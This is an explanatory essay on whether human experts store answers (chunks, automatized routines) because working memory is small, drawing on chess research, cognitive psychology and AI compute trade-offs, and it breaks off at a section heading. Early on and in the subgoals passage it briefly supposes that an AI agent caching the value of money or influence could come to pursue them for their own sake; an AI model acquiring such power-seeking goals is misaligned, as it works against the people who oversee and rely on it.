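# Do experts rely on stored answers because human working memory is small, and would AI systems do the same?

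## Working memory, chunks and stored answers

Experts in many fields do at a glance what beginners have to work out step by step, and psychologists have studied this difference most closely in chess. A chess master who looks at an unfamiliar position often knows within seconds which move deserves attention. According to *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible* (Gobet and Simon, 1998), the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who tested world-class players in the 1940s, held that masters literally "see" the next move. A novice has to work through possible moves and replies one by one. *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006) cites an estimate that even moderately skilled players generate only about four moves a minute this way. At that rate, a player who considered four moves at every turn, three turns ahead for each side, would need nearly 23 hours to generate all 5,460 moves.

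One explanation of how chess masters find good moves at a glance begins with the limits of the human mind. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, and they are slow at deliberation, which means working out an answer at the moment of decision, for example by looking ahead through possible moves. Over years of practice, they get round both limits by storing answers that would take too much effort to work out again. Computer engineers call this kind of storage caching, and the term applies to people too.

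If experts rely on stored answers because human working memory is small, human expertise may be a poor guide to artificial intelligence, since an AI system that can use more computing power for a hard decision needs stored answers less. If experts store answers for some other reason, capable AI systems may do much the same. This also matters for AI safety, because an agent that stores the conclusion that something like money or influence is worth getting, without the reasoning behind it, may come to want it for its own sake rather than as a means.

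### How small working memory is

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information while thinking. Much of the older research calls it short-term memory. In 1956 the American psychologist George Miller estimated that it holds about seven items. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, regards Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argues for a limit of three to five items, about four on average.

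The two figures differ because people who hear a list of digits group them or repeat them silently, and so recall more than the bare store can hold. Cowan therefore relied on experiments that prevent this. In some, too many items flash at once for the viewer to organise them, and in others the subject repeats a single word aloud during the presentation. The smaller figure is still open to dispute. Cowan lists seven opposing views, including that the real limit is one of time and that no separate short-term store exists. The difference between four and seven hardly matters for the question about expertise, since both are far below the 25 or so pieces in a chess position in the middle of a game.

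What counts as one item in working memory depends on what a person already knows. Cowan gives the example of the letter string "fbicbsibmirs". Twelve separate letters are too many to hold in working memory, but a reader who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four items to remember. Each of these is a chunk, a familiar pattern stored in long-term memory that takes up one place in working memory. Chunking lets the reader remember all twelve letters without any increase in the number of places.

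Using chunks takes practice. In 1954 the psychologist Sidney Smith taught volunteers to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 111 became 7. After five or ten minutes of study they could remember more binary digits, but fewer than the size of the groups would predict. They were probably still translating one group when the next arrived. After Smith drilled himself until he could translate without thinking, he could repeat about 40 binary digits. His volunteers had managed nine before learning the method.

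### What chess masters remember

De Groot had noticed something similar in chess when he showed players a position for a few seconds, took it away and asked them to rebuild it. Masters and grandmasters put 23 or 24 of 25 pieces back correctly, and weaker players far fewer. He found no large difference in how many moves the players considered or how far ahead they looked when choosing a move, though later studies that included weaker players did find differences.

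Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with three people: a master, a Class A player (a strong amateur) and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. Some positions came from real games. For others, the experimenters took the pieces from a real position and scattered them at random. The average numbers of pieces that each player put on the right squares at the first attempt were roughly these:

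| Player | Real middle game (24–26 pieces) | Real end game (12–15 pieces) | Random middle game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Class A player | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 3 |

If masters simply had better memories, they should have done better on the random boards too. Chase and Simon concluded that a master has the same narrow limit on working memory as everyone else and gets round it by recognising groups of pieces, or chunks. A player who has room for about five chunks and recalls twenty pieces must be grouping four or five pieces into each. Consistent with this, players tended to put down pieces in quick bursts separated by pauses of two seconds or more, and the experimenters took each burst to be one chunk. On this account, working memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the label gives access to the contents in long-term memory.

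Chase and Simon tested only three players, and later studies have qualified their result on random boards. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments of this kind, and the strongest group beat the weakest in 12 of them, all except Chase and Simon's. They also supply the figures in the last column above, which they read off the original graph. The advantage on random boards is small. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their tournament results, goes with recalling about one more piece on a random board and about five more on a real one. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same pattern in music and programming as well as in games. Across 28 samples, the correlation between expertise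 and recall of random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results.

This is weaker evidence against the chunk account than it may seem. Scattered pieces sometimes form familiar patterns by accident, and a person who knows more patterns will spot more of them. A computer simulation that learned chunks from real games also got better at remembering random boards as it learned more chunks. Gobet and Simon add that chess players show no memory advantage on tests unrelated to chess. Chase and Simon's original theory did need other changes, because it underestimated how large chunks are and how quickly people can store them. A revision known as template theory allows larger chunks with slots for details that vary.

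Stored patterns also save a lot of time. In Gobet and Simon's *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, chess masters who saw a real position for one second rebuilt it about as well as players one grade below them did after ten seconds. Gobet and Charness report that a simulation needed at least 300,000 of these patterns, or chunks, to reach grandmaster level. The simulation takes eight seconds to learn a new chunk and a twentieth of a second to put a known one into working memory.

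### How practice makes a task automatic

Experts must respond to patterns as well as recognise them. With practice, a task comes to need little attention or deliberate thought, and psychologists call this change automatization. Two especially influential accounts of it disagree about what limits beginners.

The first comes from experiments on visual search. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, gave people up to four characters to remember, then showed them 20 displays in rapid succession and asked whether any of those characters had appeared. In one condition, targets never served as distractors, so a person might always look for digits among consonants. In the other, a letter that was a target on one trial could be a distractor on the next. This second condition was hard, and it got much harder when people had more characters to remember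 and inspect, as one would expect if they were comparing characters one at a time. In the first condition, the extra characters made almost no difference.

Shiffrin and Schneider then observed this change in four new volunteers, who searched for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. Over 1,500 trials, they improved from catching just over half of the targets to about 90 per cent. They reported rehearsing the letters with effort for roughly the first 600 trials, and merely glancing at them later. After 2,100 trials, the experimenters swapped the two sets, so the old targets became distractors. Performance dropped below that of complete beginners, and the volunteers needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90 per cent, compared with about 900 the first time.

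So automatization depends on the same stimulus consistently requiring the same response. It is hard to undo when the required response changes, which is a drawback of storing answers. In Shiffrin and Schneider's theory, the benefit is that automatic detection saves attention, which is scarce.

In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, Logan (1988) calls a response automatic when it relies on retrieving earlier solutions from memory. In this theory, each encounter with a problem leaves its own record, called an instance. When the problem comes up again, the person starts calculating and retrieving earlier solutions at the same time, and whichever process finishes first supplies the answer. One of Logan's tasks was alphabet arithmetic, with problems such as A + 2. At first people count forward through the alphabet, but after enough repetitions they remember the answer, C.

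The race explains why practice brings large gains early and small ones later. The stored instances race against one another as well as against calculation, and the fastest one wins. The more runners there are, the sooner the first is likely to finish, but each additional runner helps less than the one before. The average response time after N encounters then follows a power function:

T(N) = a + b × N^(−c)

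Here a is the time that practice cannot remove, b is the time that practice can remove, and c sets the rate of learning. If c were 0.5, the removable part would halve by the fourth encounter and halve again by the sixteenth. Logan's theory also makes the stricter prediction that the spread of response times shrinks with the same exponent c as the average.

The prediction did not hold in two experiments by Rickard, in which people practised invented arithmetic and had switched entirely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. Logan's race theory requires one power function to fit all the answers together, but the function fitted only when calculated and remembered answers were treated separately. Rickard favours a theory in which limited attention keeps people from calculating and retrieving at the same time. In both theories, practice moves people from working an answer out to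 remembering it, but only Rickard's gives limited attention a role, and that difference matters for the argument about AI.

### Three things called a cache

The word "cache" covers several things that are easy to confuse. One is an exact stored result, such as the answer to A + 2 or the recommended reply to a standard chess opening. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, cite evidence that people answer faster when exactly the same problem is repeated. Such a result is of little use for other problems, since the learning in Rickard's experiments was highly specific to the problems people had practised.

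A learned judgement or routine, by contrast, is approximate and applies to cases the person has never met. Examples are a master's sense that a king looks exposed, or that a certain kind of position calls for a pawn advance. One small observation from Chase and Simon's study shows that this skill relies on familiar patterns within a position, and hardly at all on remembering particular games. Their master recognised four of nine positions as coming from games he knew, yet he rebuilt those hardly better than the other five (83 per cent of the pieces against 79).

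Finally, engineers build caches into computers to avoid repeating calculations. A language model, for example, stores its intermediate results for the text it has already processed so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. Such a cache returns the same result as the calculation would, only sooner, so it doesn't become outdated as an expert's opinions can. We therefore can't use the presence or absence of such caches to predict whether AI systems will think like experts.

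The question about experts and AI concerns learned judgements and routines. These let a chess master play well in a new position, but they can also go wrong when the world changes.

### Where an AI system could store or deliberate

AI systems have a rough counterpart to the choice between storing and deliberating. A modern AI model consists largely of parameters, which are numbers that its developers set by running the model on large amounts of data and adjusting it step by step. The computing this takes is called training compute. What the model learns is stored in its parameters, much as a chess master's patterns are stored in long-term memory. Each time the trained model answers a question or takes an action, it uses further computing, called inference compute. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can use more inference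 compute on a harder question by writing more steps. Training is therefore a form of amortization, because the developer does a large amount of computing once and benefits from it over many later uses. Chunks are a small human example, since one takes eight seconds to learn but only a twentieth of a second to use. Unlike a chess player, who cannot enlarge their working memory, a developer can buy more inference compute.

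### The argument and two meanings of "cause"

With these terms in place, the argument that AI systems need not resemble human experts goes as follows:

1. A person's working memory is small and deliberation is slow, and practice does little to change either.
2. Experts cache in order to make up for these limits.
3. An AI system can add inference compute when a decision calls for it.
4. Therefore an AI system faces less pressure to cache than a person does.

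The first premise, that human working memory is small, has good support, with one qualification. Gobet and Simon note in *Five Seconds or Sixty?* that people who train for it can memorise up to 100 digits read out at one per second. Trained people do this by building structures in long-term memory that act as extra short-term capacity for that one kind of material. The limit is therefore fixed for unfamiliar material and much looser for familiar material, where practice and storage have loosened it. On the third premise, chess programs show that computing can at least substitute for knowledge. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined hundreds of millions of positions per second. Gobet and Charness observe that programs generally rely on search and people on knowledge, and that both can reach a very high level because one can replace the other.

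The second premise is the doubtful one. The chess experiments show that chunks help people get around a small working memory, but not that people form chunks because working memory is small. Logan explicitly rejects the usual emphasis on scarce resources and argues that a lack of knowledge holds beginners back. In the instance theory, memory records every encounter whether or not the person is short of capacity, and people come to rely on those records because retrieving an answer becomes faster than working it out.

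The claim that human limits "cause" caching is also ambiguous. It may mean that the limits made people start caching, or that caching would fade if the limits were lifted. Either can be true without the other. Suppose a child memorizes the multiplication tables because working out 7 × 8 by repeated addition is slow and error-prone. Twenty years later, with a calculator in hand, the same person will still think of 56 before typing the problem. The habit began because calculation was slow, but it persists after that limit is removed. The instance theory allows the reverse. Memory might store solutions regardless of any limit, and people might use them only because calculation is slower. If calculation became fast enough, it would always finish before retrieval, and the stored solutions would go unused.

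The argument about AI depends on the claim that reliance on stored answers fades when deliberation takes little effort. How humans came to rely on them doesn't settle this, because AI systems have a different history. The memory experiments don't settle it either, because the participants all had ordinary working memories and thought at ordinary human speed. Evidence has to come from cases where the limits change, such as players with more or less time on the clock, or machines with far more computing power for each move.

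## The view that caching makes up for limits that AI does not share

Researchers who expect AI systems to differ from human experts usually start from human limits. In chess, this argument goes back to Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who developed the chunk account with William Chase. Simon's collaborator Gobet makes it in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, where he replies to two researchers who had found that grandmasters blunder more often in faster games. He argues that computers can make up for missing knowledge by searching intensively, but people can't, so they have to search selectively, guided by familiar patterns.

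Gobet gives two reasons why people can't replace knowledge with search. They have a limited capacity to process information, and the number of possible positions is huge. A machine may escape the first limit, but it faces the same number of positions. Looking further ahead takes much more speed, because the positions multiply with every turn. A player who considers four moves at each turn needs about a thousand times the speed to look five turns further ahead, since 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 is 1,024.

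Each chess computer that Gobet describes had an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further ahead, and he grants that these formulas contained a good deal of chess knowledge. Even so, the computers had to examine vastly more positions than a person to play equally well. Gobet therefore claims that machines can make up for missing knowledge with search much more easily than people can, which is consistent with machines using both.

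### Slow neurons and the hundred-step rule

In his essay *Cached Thoughts* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, extended the idea from chess to thinking in general and gave the slowness of neurons as a physical reason for it. Most neurons fire 10 to 20 times a second, and none fire much more than 200 times. Neuroscientists derive from this a "hundred-step rule", which says that a theory of how the brain performs a quick operation shouldn't need more than about 100 steps in a row, however many neurons work in parallel at each step.

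Yudkowsky then imagines programming a hundred billion processors that each run at only 100 steps a second. A programmer who needed quick answers from such a machine would use caching wherever possible. Brains also seem well suited to caching, since they are good at recognising things and completing patterns. He guesses that "the actual majority of human cognition consists of cache lookups".

Many of these stored thoughts come from other people. Yudkowsky recalls a story about a man who wanted to remove his chimney and remembered a neighbour's advice to knock out the fireplace and let the bricks drop down, which went badly. Yudkowsky suspects that the man would have looked harder at the idea if he had thought of it himself. One reader replied that people have no time to recompute everything, so they can check only a small fraction of what they have stored.

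The hundred-step rule gives this guess less support than it seems to. It limits how many steps can follow one another in a second or so, but a brain could use those steps to work out something new. Someone who glances into an unfamiliar room sees within a second where the chairs and people are. They recognise chairs from memory, but they can't have stored this particular arrangement. The rule also allows many more steps when a person thinks about a problem for an hour.

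Language models have a similar limit on quick answers. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the model's layers run one after another. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a 2024 essay about AI hardware, a typical model might have about 100 layers, with at least two large blocks of arithmetic in each. That makes roughly 200 steps in a row, not far from the limit neuroscientists assume for a quick human response. A reasoning model gets past this limit by taking longer, much as a person does.

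### Ten bits per second

Human slowness also shows up in behaviour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people process about 10 bits per second in a wide range of tasks. A bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains the rate as how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts as information because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not.

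Zheng and Meister ran no new experiments. As Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* reports, they combed through existing studies and converted the results into bits. Their first example is an advanced typist who copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

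Slow fingers might explain that figure, so they also looked for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one of its possible positions takes about 65 bits, so he took in roughly 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and another who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5. The rates for all the tasks they list range from about 5 bits a second to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a rough figure.

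The limit is also disputed. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that the researchers Sauerbrei and Pruszynski think it applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. The argument about caching only requires the limit to apply to deliberate thought, and Sauerbrei agrees that it does. He told Zimmer (2024), in an article for *The New York Times*, that the case for conscious tasks was "pretty airtight".

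These measurements support the premise that practice does little to speed up deliberate thought, since memory champions train hard and still stay close to 10 bits a second. They also show that stored knowledge helps expert typists, who slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Familiarity with English lets them produce many more correct keystrokes from the same low rate of information, much as chunks let a chess master hold many more pieces in the same few places in working memory.

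The cause of the limit is still unknown. Slow neurons are an unlikely explanation, because a single neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person. The front part of the human brain alone has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies, and Zheng and Meister have found no convincing account of why it can't run several trains of thought at once. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. One suggestion is that brains evolved to steer an animal that can only be in one place and so needs to make only one decision at a time. If that is right, people think slowly because of how the brain is organised, and a machine organised the same way would have the same limit even with faster components.

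### Three human limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist and computer scientist Tom Griffiths argues that human intelligence has its particular character because people have to solve problems under three constraints.

The first limit is time. A person has to learn everything in well under a million hours, sometimes from very few examples, so people need strong built-in expectations that lead them to the right conclusion from little data. Machines can have much more experience. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens, which would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud.

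Computation is the second constraint, and the most important one for caching. An engineer who needs results sooner can add computers, but a person has one brain of fixed capacity. Griffiths argues that people cope by breaking problems into parts they can solve separately or parts that let them reuse partial solutions from earlier experience. This reuse is a form of caching, though he doesn't use the term.

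Finally, people need language and teaching to pass on what they know because they can't copy the contents of one brain into another. Engineers can copy what one AI system has learned directly into another. The human constraints also make each other worse, since a person who is short of time can't make up for it by adding computing power or using a second brain.

Griffiths argues that people use subgoals, the intermediate aims on the way to a final goal, because their computation is limited. He thinks a system with enough computation could plan all the way to its final goal. Early AI researchers modelled their programs on human problem-solving and gave subgoals a central place. Griffiths cites Go experts who found the moves of more recent programs alien because they couldn't see what the moves were for. The programs chose those moves because they slightly improved the chance of winning many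 moves later.

A system that never formed subgoals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else, could never come to want them for their own sake. That would be good news, but planning without subgoals would take an enormous amount of computation. In a chess game of 40 moves on each side, considering only four moves at every turn would produce about 10^48 different games. The Go programs normally stop planning partway through a game and use learned estimates of who is winning, so their strange moves are poor evidence of what a system without stored judgement would do.

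Griffiths expects a machine to resemble people if it faces the same constraints, as a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth might. In an earlier talk, *Humans* (2019), he said that every realistic agent, whether a person or a computer, has limited computing. On his account, then, AI systems have limits too, but looser ones than people have, and the case for expecting them to cache less depends on how much looser they are.

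### Larger machines and cheaper computing

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom expects the difference to be very large. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints a list from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes these comparisons:

| Feature | Human brain | Digital machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one component | about 200 operations per second | about 2 billion per second |
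| Speed of internal signals | at most 120 metres per second | up to 300 million metres per second |
| Number of components | just under 100 billion neurons, with skull size and energy as limits | enough to fill a warehouse or more |
| Working memory | four or five chunks | larger, with no figure given |
| Long-term memory | about a billion bits, on one estimate | roughly a hundred times that in a cheap smartphone |

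Bostrom warns that comparing human working memory directly with the memory chips in a computer would be misleading. He still expects machines to have larger working memories, and suggests that this might let them grasp intuitively what people can only work through by slow calculation. How much a larger memory would help depends on what it does. Pen and paper already give people extra storage, but don't let them see at once how everything they have written down fits together.

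Several items on Bostrom's list would make caching more useful for a machine. Computers can easily store a lot of information long term, so they can keep more answers. Copies of an AI program could also share memories by exchanging files, and Bostrom imagines a billion copies whose memories each include everything any of them learned in the previous hour. One copy could then work out an answer and save it so the others wouldn't have to. But better hardware makes both deliberating and storing answers easier, and Bostrom's comparisons don't establish which will benefit more.

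*The Bitter Lesson*, a well-known essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019), leaves the same question open. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more and more computing are the most effective in the long run. Researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own understanding into their programs. That helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods overtook these programs as computing became cheaper. In chess, deep search beat programs with more human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, and speech recognition and computer vision went through similar changes.

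Sutton says that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving with more computing. Learning produces stored judgement. In Go, for example, programs learned how good a position is by playing against themselves. Sutton is therefore arguing against knowledge that researchers put in by hand, not against stored knowledge in general. His essay gives a good reason to think that AI systems don't need the answers that human experts have stored, but no reason to think that they won't store their own.

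Sotala (2016) draws the opposite conclusion from research on expertise in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He argues that AI systems can't calculate every possibility either, so they also have to learn regularities in the world. Human experts have learned to act on the smallest set of cues that tells them what to do. Sotala considers this in a sense the best possible solution, so he expects AI systems to arrive at roughly similar ones. But choosing well with as little thought as possible is the right aim only for someone with limited capacity for thought. An AI system with ample computing power might benefit from checking many more cues to make a slightly better decision.

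### The Rubik's cube

Griffiths illustrates the difference between people and machines with the Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred short routines. They also use subgoals, such as completing one side first, and solve the cube in about 50 moves. A team of mathematicians and programmers used a great deal of computing to prove that 20 moves are always enough. Griffiths says that the shortest solutions are stored in a gigantic lookup table.

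If that were so, the example would count against his view. The machine has much more computing power than the person, yet it would store far more and deliberate less, because it would only have to look up the right entry in its table.

But the team didn't make such a table. In *God's Number is 20*, Rokicki, Kociemba and colleagues describe how they divided the cube's 43 quintillion positions into about 2.2 billion sets. They then used symmetry and other shortcuts to reduce the number of sets to about 56 million, according to the account quoted in Kotaku's *The Number 20 Is God's Number*. Their program solved each set in about 20 seconds, or about 35 years of processor time in total. It looked for any solution of 20 moves or fewer rather than the shortest. A table with just one byte for each position would fill 43 billion gigabytes.

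So the team relied on search, as we would expect from Griffiths's theory, but partly because a complete table would have been so large. If a machine had to solve a smaller puzzle millions of times, a table might well use fewer resources than repeated search. Whether a machine with ample resources searches or stores answers depends on the resources each method needs and on how often the same problem returns.

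The human solvers manage with a few hundred routines at most because each one applies to a great many positions. Small memories and slow deliberation may therefore explain why people store so few answers, and such general ones, even if other agents would have their own reasons to store answers.

### Clock speed and the speed of thought

Another weakness is the comparison between neurons and computer chips. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, contrasts transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire at most a hundred times a second. On those numbers, a machine would still be at least ten thousand times faster even if one neural operation took a thousand transistor operations, a possibility the source considers.

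*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* describes the delays that this leaves out. The AI chips of that time ticked about a billion times a second, but they needed about 30 ticks just to fetch data from the nearest memory. To use the chip efficiently, a large block of arithmetic had to run for about 100 microseconds, or more than 100,000 ticks. A model that had to complete 200 such blocks in a row needed 20 milliseconds for each token, so it produced about 50 tokens a second, which is not much faster than a person reads.

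The essay also puts the computing power of the human brain at about 10^15 operations a second, enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. If that estimate is roughly right, people have plenty of computing power but can't direct most of it at a question of their choice. This fits Zheng and Meister's finding that a brain with billions of neurons follows one train of thought at a time.

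In the discussion below the essay, an engineer answered that chips built for a single model could run about a million times faster than the brain. The essay's author doubted this, partly because signals need time to cross so much hardware. The argument that AI can easily deliberate at length doesn't depend on who is right. The limit of fifty tokens a second applied to one chain of reasoning, and the same chip could work on many other requests during the 20 milliseconds each token took. A developer can run thousands of chains in parallel and choose among the results, or leave one running for days, whereas a person can't reason in parallel this way and tires after a few hours.

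Running more chains of reasoning in parallel does not fully substitute for running one chain faster, though. When each step depends on the one before, a thousand chips may finish no sooner than one. An AI system that has to answer quickly may therefore still depend on stored judgement, even if its owner could pay for far more computing.

### What the view predicts

With these corrections, the view makes the testable prediction that an AI system's performance should depend less on stored judgements as inference compute gets cheaper relative to training and storage. The comparison matters because a fall in the price of all computing would also make it easier to store answers. The prediction doesn't cover exact answers stored in a table, for which the reasoning is different, as the Rubik's cube shows.

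One way to test the prediction is to compare a system that has good stored judgement with one that has poor judgement, while giving both the same amount of inference compute, C. The advantage of good judgement is then:

G(C) = P_good(C) − P_poor(C)

Here P is how well each system performs. If the view is right, G should shrink as C grows, and a machine with poor judgement should nearly catch up once both have plenty of time to think. If G stays the same, deliberation improves performance without replacing stored judgement. If G grows, good judgement makes deliberation more productive, and systems with more computing power have more reason to store what they learn.

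A shrinking gap can also be misleading. On an easy task, G falls to zero once both systems get everything right. The weaker system might also learn while deliberating at length, store what it learns, and so catch up by acquiring judgement of its own. A fair test therefore needs problems that stay hard however much computing the systems use, and a way to see what the weaker system has stored while working on them.

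## The view that caching pays whenever thinking has a cost

A rival view holds that any reasoner with finite resources should store an answer it will need often enough, however much it can hold in working memory, because working out the answer again takes time and energy that could go to something else. This applies to data centres as well as brains. On this view, a small working memory gives people an additional reason to store answers, but an AI system without that limit would still have reason to store them to save time and energy.

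On both views, there is less reason to cache answers when deliberation takes fewer resources. The views differ on how much reason remains for a machine with abundant computing. The answer depends on several factors besides the resources that thinking takes.

### Thinking as an expense

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the general form of this view. The second author is the same Tom Griffiths who traces the character of human intelligence to three human constraints. Resource-rational analysis is a method for working out how a mind ought to think, given what thinking costs it. A researcher specifies the problem, the mental operations available and the price of each, derives the best way to use them, and then checks whether people behave that way. The value of a way of deciding, h, is:

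value(h) = E[u(result)] − E[cost(time, resources, λ)]

E stands for expected value, the average over what might happen. The first term is the expected usefulness of the resulting decision. The second is the opportunity cost of thinking, or what the agent gives up by deliberating. It depends on how long the method takes, how much mental capacity it uses, and λ, the value a unit of that capacity could produce elsewhere per unit of time.

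Working memory plays only a small part in this view. Lieder and Griffiths assume that a mind has a limited set of basic operations and limited speed, and they mention limited working memory as one of several further constraints it might have. The second term would still apply to an agent that could hold a million things in mind at once. Lieder and Griffiths adapted the theory from bounded optimality, which AI researchers developed in the 1980s and 1990s to describe the best program that a given machine could run.

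Choosing how to think also takes time and effort. If people solved this equation before every decision, choosing a method would often take more effort than the decision was worth. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, development and learning have already settled most of these choices, so people can usually rely on a simple rule. They also think that storing a separate rule for every situation would take far too many resources, not least because the person would have to pick the right one each time.

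This argument covers when caching would be worthwhile, not whether a particular mind or machine caches at those times. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how close people come to the ideal. In one kind of perceptual experiment they review, people gathered more evidence than would have maximized their reward per second.

### Reusing earlier inferences

*Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) applies the same idea to judgements about probability. Most computer algorithms for such judgements are "memoryless", so answering the same question twice takes twice the work. Gershman and Goodman consider this wasteful for a brain that faces many related questions. They propose amortized inference, in which the reasoner stores the result of one inference and reuses it in others, spreading the work of the first over many later uses.

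They tested whether people do this with a story about bribery in an army. A general commands two officers, one of whom has two subordinates. The general defects with probability 0.5, and everyone else defects with probability 0.7 if their superior does and 0.3 if not. Participants learned what some of the soldiers had done and judged whether another would defect. One question was about the officer with two subordinates, given what both subordinates had done. A harder question was about the general, and participants could use their answer to the easier question to work it out.

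One group of 73 people saw the easier question first, and another 73 saw it after the harder one. In the first group, Gershman and Goodman could partly predict each person's answer to the harder question by putting that person's earlier answer, errors included, into the formula. The correlation was 0.28 in the first group and −0.11, indistinguishable from zero, in the second. In a second experiment, people who had seen the easier question first also answered the harder one faster, relative to a similar question that had no easier version among the others.

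A correlation of 0.28 is modest, and these results, like those of the chess experiments, don't explain why people store answers. They do show how quickly it happens. People had no years of practice and saw each question only once, yet they reused an answer they had given a minute or so before.

Gershman and Goodman also consider which inferences are worth storing, since storing all of them may take up too much memory. Storing a complex inference saves more computation but uses more memory, and there is little need to store it if the reasoner can assemble the answer from simpler pieces already in memory. Frequent inferences are more worth storing than rare ones.

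### When a stored answer breaks even

Suppose an agent will need the same answer N times, with all costs measured in the same unit, such as cents. Working out the answer costs t each time. Storing it costs S once, and recalling it costs r each time. A stored answer may be out of date or not quite fit the new case, which costs an average of e per use.

Without a cache the agent pays N × t. With one it pays S + N × (r + e). Caching is therefore cheaper when:

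N × (t − r − e) > S

If t = 100, r = 1, e = 9 and S = 9,000, each use saves 90, so caching gives a net saving after more than 100 uses. If more efficient thinking lowers t to 20, each use saves only 10 and the agent needs more than 900 uses. If t falls to 10, each use saves nothing, so no number of uses makes caching worthwhile.

| Case | t | r | e | S | Uses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive thinking | 100 | 1 | 9 | 9,000 | more than 100 |
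| Thinking five times cheaper | 20 | 1 | 9 | 9,000 | more than 900 |
| Thinking ten times cheaper | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9,000 | never pays |
| All computing ten times cheaper | 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 900 | more than 1,000 |

In the last row, recall and storage get cheaper along with thinking, and this still favours deliberation. The break-even point would stay where it was if stored answers were always right, but cheaper computing doesn't reduce the harm from an out-of-date answer. As computing gets cheaper, that harm makes up a growing share of caching's drawbacks.

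AI engineers now have to make this calculation. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and choosing each click. An agent that adds events to a calendar all day works out the same clicks every time. Its owner can instead have a language model turn the procedure into a short program that calls the model only once per request, to read the event's title and date. This is caching in the sense of storing a routine, since the program also works for new events.

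Across seven kinds of task and three language models, the programs that worked cut the computation needed for each use by at least 94 per cent. They made up for the computation spent writing them after 1.4 to 15.5 uses. But nine of the 20 recorded attempts to write a program failed, including one at a spreadsheet task that used the equivalent of about three million tokens and produced nothing usable. S is therefore uncertain in advance, and any estimate of it has to include failed attempts.

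A stored program also stops working when someone redesigns the screen. If the chance of a redesign is one in ten at each use, a program lasts ten uses on average, too few to recover the cost of the most expensive of the programs Ming and colleagues measured. They designed a system that estimates future uses from past ones and writes a program only when the expected savings cover the cost. In simulations with real sequences of requests, the system spent 17.3 per cent less on average than an agent that worked out every request from scratch.

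In one of their results, stored programs were more reliable than agents that deliberated afresh, contrary to the usual picture of a stored answer as quick but slightly worse. On 180 tasks with matching inputs, the programs succeeded 178 times and the agents 157 times. The comparison favors the programs, because they had already passed a test and nobody had changed the software since. Still, an agent that deliberates afresh can make a new mistake each time. Where a tested routine is more reliable than new thinking, e is negative, and caching can be worthwhile even if thinking takes no more effort than recall.

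### A table or a calculation

The rule treats S and e as separate, but a designer can often reduce one by accepting more of the other. *The Compilation of Decision Models* (Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz, 2013), a 1989 conference paper that went online in 2013, works out this tradeoff for medical diagnosis. It compares a machine that weighs the evidence when the patient arrives with one that has a table of the right decision, to treat or not, for every combination of findings.

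A table that covers n yes-or-no findings needs 2^n entries. Ten findings need 1,024 entries, and thirty need more than a billion. The table therefore usually has to leave some findings out, which makes the decisions based on it worse than those the calculation would have produced. Heckerman and colleagues compare the two machines over their whole period of use. For each, they take the average value of its decisions, subtract the harm from delay, multiply by the number of cases, and then subtract the cost of memory.

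Having more cases doesn't always favour the table, because it multiplies the benefit of better decisions as well as the harm from delay. If the calculation gives better advice and the delay does little harm, the calculation's advantage grows with every patient. Similarly, under the break-even rule, caching is never worthwhile when t is less than r + e. The table is better when delay is harmful and a few findings are enough to decide most cases.

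### Many copies of one model

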